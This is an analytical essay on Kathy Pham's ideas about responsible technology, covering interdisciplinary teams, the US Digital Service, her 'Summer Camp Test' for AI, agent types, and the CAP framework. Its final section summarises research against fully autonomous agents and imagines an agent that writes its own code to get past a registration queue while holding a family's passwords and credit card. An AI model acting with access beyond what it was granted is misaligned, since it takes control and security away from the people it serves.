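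There is some evidence that different people notice different harms. Researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, one of the challenge's grantees, found that over time students tended to remember and apply the ethics closest to their own identity. The Mozilla Foundation took this to suggest "that empathy has limits". In Abdalla and colleagues' survey, 58 per cent of men were not concerned about military use of their work, compared with 30 per cent of other respondents. The researchers treat such subgroup results as exploratory. If both patterns hold among working engineers, a more varied team should spot more problems.

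Neither study followed a team far enough to see whether spotting a problem led to a better product. Airbnb's results don't fill that gap, because they concern a specialist team with executive support and provide little information about the variety of people on it. Pham's argument also combines several kinds of variety. A team can include a lawyer and a sociologist but still consist of people who grew up in the same suburb and may never have met a trucker. A convincing test would have reviewers compare similar products from teams of different make-up without knowing which team built which.

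### The language gap

A team drawn from several disciplines can still fail to act if its members do not understand each other. Pham told All Tech Is Human that the biggest barrier she had seen to responsible technology was "the language gap between disciplines", by which she meant that each has different priorities, assumptions and shared knowledge. Engineers may be unable to turn a concern raised by responsible technology specialists into a task, and may describe a difficulty in terms that mean little to those specialists.

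For example, a specialist might ask that a hiring tool "treat applicants fairly". To act on this, an engineer has to know which groups to compare, what measure to use, how large a gap is acceptable and whether a bad result will delay the launch. These are partly moral questions, and the engineer should not have to answer them alone. But the specialist may not know which data the company holds.

Pham proposes placing "responsible tech champions" inside product teams, as some companies do with security champions. A security champion is usually a developer with some extra training who watches for vulnerabilities and knows when to call in specialists. Pham wants product teams to help shape the concepts behind responsible tech, and the experts to take part in product decisions.

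The comparison with security also shows a weakness in the proposal. Security teams can often demonstrate a vulnerability and rate its severity on a standard scale. Someone who warns that a feature may make teenagers lonelier can do neither, and will find it harder to delay a release. Colleagues could also leave such concerns entirely to the champion. Building on Pham's 2018 point about performance reviews, companies could partly address these problems by counting the champion's work in decisions about pay and promotion. Otherwise, champions would be doing this work on top of their regular jobs without reward.

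The Shorenstein Center's *Product Management and Society Playbook* comes closer to a shared procedure. Pham led its development, working with four former teaching assistants from her Harvard course. Its nine sections follow the stages of building a product, and each explains why the public interest matters at that stage and suggests questions and tactics. It asks teams to consider "impacted non-users" as well as users, since user feedback can miss them. The case studies include California's child welfare system, the unified government websites of Peru, Argentina and Mexico, and the workplace messaging service Slack. They show that the methods are usable but, because the examples were chosen, not how often the methods work.

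### The Digital Service as a model

The US Digital Service tried much of this inside government. In June 2025, Pham and Emily Tavoulareas, who co-founded the service's team at the Department of Veterans Affairs, published an oral history of how the service began. Berkman Klein Center's *United States Digital Service Origins* (2025) describes nearly 50 interviews, with complete transcripts and a timeline. According to Digital Government Hub's *United States Digital Service Origins* (2025), the archive covers 2009 to 2015, so it starts well before the HealthCare.gov failure that people usually treat as the agency's origin.

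In *Revisiting the Origins of Civic Tech*, Moynihan interviewed the two founders, who said that "more often than not, the technology was the easy part." They credited small teams that combined engineering with design, product management and procurement, and that worked alongside agency staff. A project usually began with a "discovery sprint", about two weeks of watching how a service worked and talking to the people who ran and used it, before anyone proposed a solution. The recruiters assessed candidates' technical skill and how they worked with others.

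They also listed backing from the organisation's highest office as a reason for success. This fits the evidence from Airbnb and qualifies Pham's claim that power lies with the builders. The Digital Service's teams could bypass an agency's usual hierarchy because the White House supported them. Depending on that support also left the service vulnerable when a new administration had different priorities.

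Tavoulareas told Moynihan that the agency's successor, the US DOGE Service, overwhelmingly favoured engineers and developers, whereas design and product roles had been critical to the original agency. Moynihan thinks DOGE has destroyed much of the state's capacity and harmed the public. Any such damage cannot be attributed to its choice of staff alone, because DOGE also had a different mission, centred on efficiency and cutting costs. Its record is therefore not a clear test of Pham's argument about expertise. Pham and Tavoulareas are also not neutral, since they helped found the agency that DOGE replaced and gathered its history largely from former colleagues.

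Tavoulareas admitted that both organisations began from the premise that government was failing to deliver what it had promised. She also acknowledged that outsiders are valuable because they do not share an institution's habits, but tend to adapt to it if they stay too long. If she is right, the benefit of hiring people from other fields fades, and an employer has to keep hiring them.

In 2019, when the Digital Service was still an obvious place to go, Pham urged Harvard's graduates to consider public service. She later told Moynihan that state and local governments had since hired many of the technologists who left or were forced out of federal jobs, and she also recommended non-profits, think tanks and government contractors. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that universities support students who want such work, much as US law graduates can get loan forgiveness for public service. They expect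 ethics teaching to affect students most when they have a real alternative to working for the companies that worry them.

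## What AI should do and what people should keep for themselves

Even a well-chosen team has to decide which tasks to give to AI, and Pham's approach to that decision has changed since 2024. She first wrote about a chore she would gladly have given to AI but that it could not do, and she now speaks about something AI can do that parents may want to keep doing themselves.

### The Summer Camp Test

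Pham (2024), in *Forget the Turing Test. AI needs to pass the Summer Camp Test*, a Fortune article of 2 February, described the chore of signing up three children under ten for summer camp. She said that parents often begin six months ahead, and that she had waited that day in a 47-minute online queue to reach a registration website. Parents have to fill eight weeks with programmes at the right time, place and price. They also want to know where their children's friends are going, whether a camp's atmosphere would suit their children and whether families can share the driving.

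ChatGPT's launch, Pham wrote, had brought AI close to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that people can't tell it from a human. She proposed summer camp as a better test because no assistant on the market could take over the job. The article makes three claims that a reader can accept or reject separately:

- AI that cannot plan a child's summer is not about to take over the world.
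- Companies design AI assistants for the people who need them least.
- Developers should build AI to solve real problems.

Part of scheduling children's camps is the kind of puzzle computers could handle long before chatbots. Three children and eight weeks make 24 slots, and four possible camps for each slot give about 281 trillion combinations. Scheduling software can quickly discard most of them using the family's budget and the driving distances. Collecting the prices, dates and friends' plans is harder, and so is booking before the places run out. Luck matters too, since a parent may have to pay for one camp before hearing from another.

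### Camp registration as evidence about danger

Pham concluded from this failure that readers should take "AI futurist doomsday hysteria with a grain of salt" and worry once AI passed her test. She treated predictions of catastrophe and utopia as the same kind of hype, and did not discuss any specific way AI might cause a disaster.

The first claim is the weakest of the three because the limits of assistants in February 2024 are weak evidence about later systems, which are what people who warn of catastrophe mostly worry about. The assistants Pham had in mind mainly answered questions. AI agents, which also take actions towards a goal, can now open websites and fill in forms, and by late 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

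Camp planning is also a poor measure of how dangerous AI is. A system that can write malicious software could still get stuck on a camp's website, perhaps because the site blocks automated visitors or needs a parent's signature on a medical form, while an agent that registered all three children without a mistake might be harmless. Waiting for AI to pass the test before preparing precautions would be risky, because they take time to prepare. The test worked better as a check on sales talk, since any parent who had heard that AI was all-powerful could compare the claim with a familiar chore.

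It is unclear whether AI would pass Pham's camp registration test today. There seems to be no public test from 2026 of a consumer agent on a full registration, and Pham never set a pass mark. A fair test would give agents and parents the same family's calendar, budget and preferences, then compare how many weeks they filled, what they spent, what they got wrong and how much of the parent's time the agent still needed.

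The closest evidence comes from *Reducing Frictions in Access to Childcare*, a trial for families on the waiting list for public pre-kindergarten in New Haven, Connecticut. A chatbot in English and Spanish suggests other childcare, identifies subsidies families can probably get and lists the documents they need. An AI agent can then visit providers' websites, check eligibility, prepare applications, send emails and, where feasible, submit the forms. Families in the control group get only standard outreach information. Parents authorise what the agent does and people supervise it, so even a very good result would not show that AI could do the whole job alone.

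### Who gets the help

Pham's other two claims do not depend on whether AI agents can register a child. Developers still have to choose whose problems to work on next if the agents fail at this task, and if they succeed, it matters which families get to use them.

Pham thought companies were tailoring assistants to "professionals ensconced in the corporate realm". She contrasted these people with her mother, who had limited English, little experience with technology and a job that paid less than the minimum wage, and who did not have 47 minutes to wait in a queue. The criticism also applies to Workday, Pham's employer at the time, because it sells to companies. She wrote that she was expressing these opinions only as a parent.

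The New Haven trial is designed for families more like the one Pham grew up in, but better help with applications has limits. *High Costs Keep 12.6 Million Kids Out of Summer Programs, Report Finds* (Walsh, 2026) covers a report by the Afterschool Alliance, which campaigns for such programmes. The report found that cost keeps out nearly half of the US children whose parents want a place. An agent can look for a cheaper camp or a subsidy, but for many families neither will exist. The Alliance recommends more public and private funding.

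Popular camps also have a fixed number of places. If every family had an agent, the places might fill within seconds, and families with the fastest agents would get them. So agents would help poorer families only while richer families didn't have them, unless camps allocated places differently, for example by lottery.

The third claim is hard to dispute, so it rules out very little. Pham's examples of real problems ranged from camp logistics to research on new drugs, and a company building a general-purpose model could say that it serves both. The claim is more useful as a question about a single product, as Pham applied it in her work on agents.

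### Choosing and checking an agent

Workday's *Beyond Automation* includes the transcript of a talk on AI agents that Pham gave for the company's podcast. It is undated, but she mentions 20 years of Workday's data, and the company began in 2005, so the talk is probably from 2025. Workday also sells the kind of agents the talk describes.

Pham said an agent perceives its surroundings, reasons about the next step, carries it out and sometimes learns from the result. An ordinary weather program gives everyone the same forecast, while a weather agent would adapt to the user and might make rain graphics for a meteorologist or suggest clothes to a parent dressing a child for school. She then described six types of agents.

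| Type | How it works | Pham's example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Follows preset rules and does not learn | A chatbot that takes answers from a list |
| Model-based | Uses a model of its surroundings to decide | Shop stock control that weighs storage costs against shortages |
| Goal-based | Looks for any way to reach a goal | Winning a game of chess |
| Utility-based | Scores possible outcomes and seeks the best | A treatment plan that balances health, cost and risk |
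| Learning | Adapts to new data and experience | A system that takes in new results from clinical trials |
| Multi-agent | Coordinates several agents | Transport routes that use live weather forecasts |

Pham offered the types of agent as a guide to choosing a method, but they are less helpful for deciding how much power an agent should have. A simple reactive program that rejects job applicants has more power over people than a sophisticated learning agent that only makes suggestions. The treatment plan also depends on someone's moral choice about how much extra cost a given improvement in health is worth. An agent can apply that choice to thousands of patients without any of them knowing what it is.

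Pham wanted teams to study users and ask "if we should even build these agentic AI systems at all" before they start building. They should assess the risks of training a model on the data they have and of connecting systems to each other, and decide how much automation is acceptable. She said this assessment has to continue from the first idea to the delivered service, along with testing and monitoring. When choosing tools, a team may find that older rule-based software is enough, or that "no AI or machine learning is needed at all".

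This is sound advice, and unusual in a talk that promotes a vendor's products. But Pham gave no example of an agent Workday had decided not to build or a customer it had advised to do without AI, so listeners can't tell how often Workday decides against using AI.

The agents she described also differ greatly in how much harm a mistake could do. One reads a photograph of a hotel receipt and adds the expense to a report, where the employee can see and correct an error. Another recommends "top talent" to recruiters, and a person it leaves out may never know, which is partly why cases like *Mobley v. Workday* are hard to bring. A third suggests successors for senior jobs by identifying "high-potential employees". Pham thought connecting anonymous staff surveys to this planning could help. That could be harmless if the surveys were connected only by department, but connecting them to individuals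 could reveal who wrote what, the sort of risk she had warned about in connecting systems.

### AI in the loop

Pham spoke more freely about how people and machines should divide work in a public conversation with Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab who studies how people relate to robots. The event was part of a Workday promotional tour. The transcript, in Workday's *Unleashing Humanity's Edge in the Age of AI*, is again undated, but Pham said she had joined the company about two years earlier, as generative AI was taking off, which also suggests 2025.

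Darling argued that people should compare AI with animals rather than with humans. Farmers used oxen because oxen could do things that people couldn't. Pham extended the comparison, saying that a machine can read 80 books overnight, which she cannot, but that in other parts of a job she would tell the horse, "no, no, no, I want to do that part". She said an organisation has to understand in detail how its people work to know which parts those are.

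This is the idea behind "AI in the loop", the phrase from her 2018 project. A company with a human in the loop might build a system that ranks job applicants and then have a recruiter approve 200 rankings a day. The recruiter has to keep up with the system and may soon approve nearly everything. A company that put AI in the loop would first look at how the recruiter spends the day and might find that arranging interviews takes up most of it. It could automate that part and leave the recruiter more time to read applications.

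The reversed phrase should not entirely replace "human in the loop", because a human in the loop can be a safeguard. A good system can fit both phrases. The New Haven researchers describe their agent as "human-in-the-loop", and it is also meant to fit into the lives of families who need childcare.

By then, Pham had softened her complaint about hype into a hope that organisations would start from a problem again. She said many now wanted to use AI but had no answer when someone asked "for what?", which she attributed partly to pressure from company leaders. Darling saw the same habit in organisations that "sprinkle it on everything" for fear of being left behind.

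Pham also hoped that more people would count as builders of AI. She said a doctor who knows what a practice needs can now put together an assistant for it with a little help, although building an entire hospital system still takes developers. This could partly solve the problem she had described in "share the reins", because the expert no longer has to persuade an engineer to listen. But the doctor may know nothing about security or testing, and may skip the checks in Pham's talk because nobody in the clinic asks for them. If builders are responsible for what their software does, as she has argued since 2018, that responsibility now falls on many people with no training for it.

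Pham's example of bias came from home, where some voice devices do not understand visiting relatives with strong Vietnamese accents. She tells her children that companies have to fix this "because that's what bias looks like". The fault is easier to measure than most of the harms in her earlier talks, since a company can count how many words a device gets wrong for each group of speakers. It also relates to her complaint about who gets help, because someone with limited English might gain more than most from an assistant that takes spoken instructions, but would lose that benefit if it could not follow their accent.

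### Human agency and the CAP framework

By the time of her interview with All Tech Is Human, Pham's main worry had shifted from AI doing too little to "the erosion of human agency", especially at times when people would most like to hold on to it. She said AI used to support people's decisions but now shapes them and sometimes quietly takes them over, including decisions about what people watch, how they work and how they take part in public life.

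Pham did not want people to keep every decision. Sometimes they are glad to give up some agency in return for help, and at other times they want to keep it "because we find purpose in it". She called AI systems that strengthen a person's intentions rather than override them "Agents of Purpose", which later became the name of her lab.

Pham said some things must remain human "for meaning, dignity, and accountability". These reasons can lead to different conclusions about the same task. A manager who finds no meaning in writing performance reviews may be happy to automate them, while the employee may feel insulted at being judged by software. The employee then has more reason than the manager to keep the task human, but the employer usually decides for both of them.

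The lab bases its work on Pham's CAP (Capability, Agency, Purpose) framework. Harvard Kennedy School describes it as a way to consider what AI can do, what people should still choose to do themselves, and why. The camp registration example that follows illustrates how the framework might work, but it is not Pham's own analysis.

On capability, agents can plausibly search, compare and fill in forms, though nobody has shown that they can manage the whole job. On agency, a parent would probably want to approve the final choice, the payment and any medical details, and a child may have opinions about the camp. On purpose, a 47-minute queue seems to benefit no one, but phoning another parent to ask where their daughter is going can keep up a friendship between two families, and an agent that found out the answer would remove the reason to call. It is sensible to split the task so that the agent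 does the waiting and the paperwork.

### The bedtime story

Kathy Pham's website lists a talk called "AI Agents and Agency", with the question "Should AI read bedtime stories to our kids?" Neither the site nor her Harvard profile gives her answer. She may have discussed related questions at a product managers' conference in Chicago on 7 October 2026, where Mind the Product (2026) had scheduled her to speak about building products responsibly. In its recap, Mind the Product promises videos and write-ups but does not mention her talk. One attendee's takeaway was to ask "should we?" before "can we?", but the attendee did not say who gave that advice.

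There is good evidence about what AI can do. In *Same Benefits, Different Communication Patterns*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 90 children aged three to six to hear a story from either an adult or a smart speaker that asked questions along the way and responded to the answers. The two groups understood the story about equally well. The children spoke more clearly to the speaker, but with the adult they said more, used more varied words and kept closer to the subject. In a 2022 experiment with 117 children of the same ages, Ying Xu and other colleagues again found that a machine's questions improved understanding much as a person's did.

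These experiments measured how well children understood a story and how they talked during it. A parent reading at bedtime may care little about either, and may instead want to be with the child at the end of the day or hear about something that happened at school. A comprehension score would not measure that loss. Tapp Jaksa (2026) makes this argument in an opinion piece, *AI Can Read to Our Children. That Doesn’t Mean It Should*. She writes that some children already fall asleep to a smart speaker, and that AI can imitate the sound of warmth and attention without experiencing them.

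The companies that make these devices have their own interests. Darling told Pham that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, makes fart noises on request and then offers to sell an "extreme" package of them for $2.99. Darling has had to teach her children to say no. Pham, who once worked for a consumer protection regulator, replied that companies have a responsibility not to make such purchases so easy.

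The case against having a machine read to children is weaker for families with less time or education. A parent who works nights, or who cannot read the books a child brings home, may be choosing between a recorded voice and no story. Pham's mother might have welcomed such a device for some books and still wanted to tell her own stories in Vietnamese. CAP covers what people should "choose" to do, but many parents can make that choice only if their working hours allow it. The framework is useful for identifying what a family would lose, but it cannot settle whether the help is worth that loss.

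### Limits on autonomy

Other researchers would draw a firmer line than Pham. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control. They rank systems by how much the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, it determines which tools the program uses and whether it takes another step. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code without human limits, and they think nobody should build such a system. They are most concerned about safety, including threats to human life, and support agents that leave people with some control.

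Pham has not proposed such a limit. She would have teams decide case by case how much automation is acceptable, and her later work is concerned with meaning at least as much as safety, so the two approaches disagree about which cases matter. A speaker that reads a fixed text aloud has almost no autonomy and would rank near the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but reading aloud is Pham's main example of something people might want to keep for themselves. Mitchell and colleagues would be much more troubled by an agent that wrote its own code to get through a camp's queue. A parent asking Pham's three questions might use that agent, since the queue has no purpose worth protecting, without asking what else it could do with the family's passwords and credit card.
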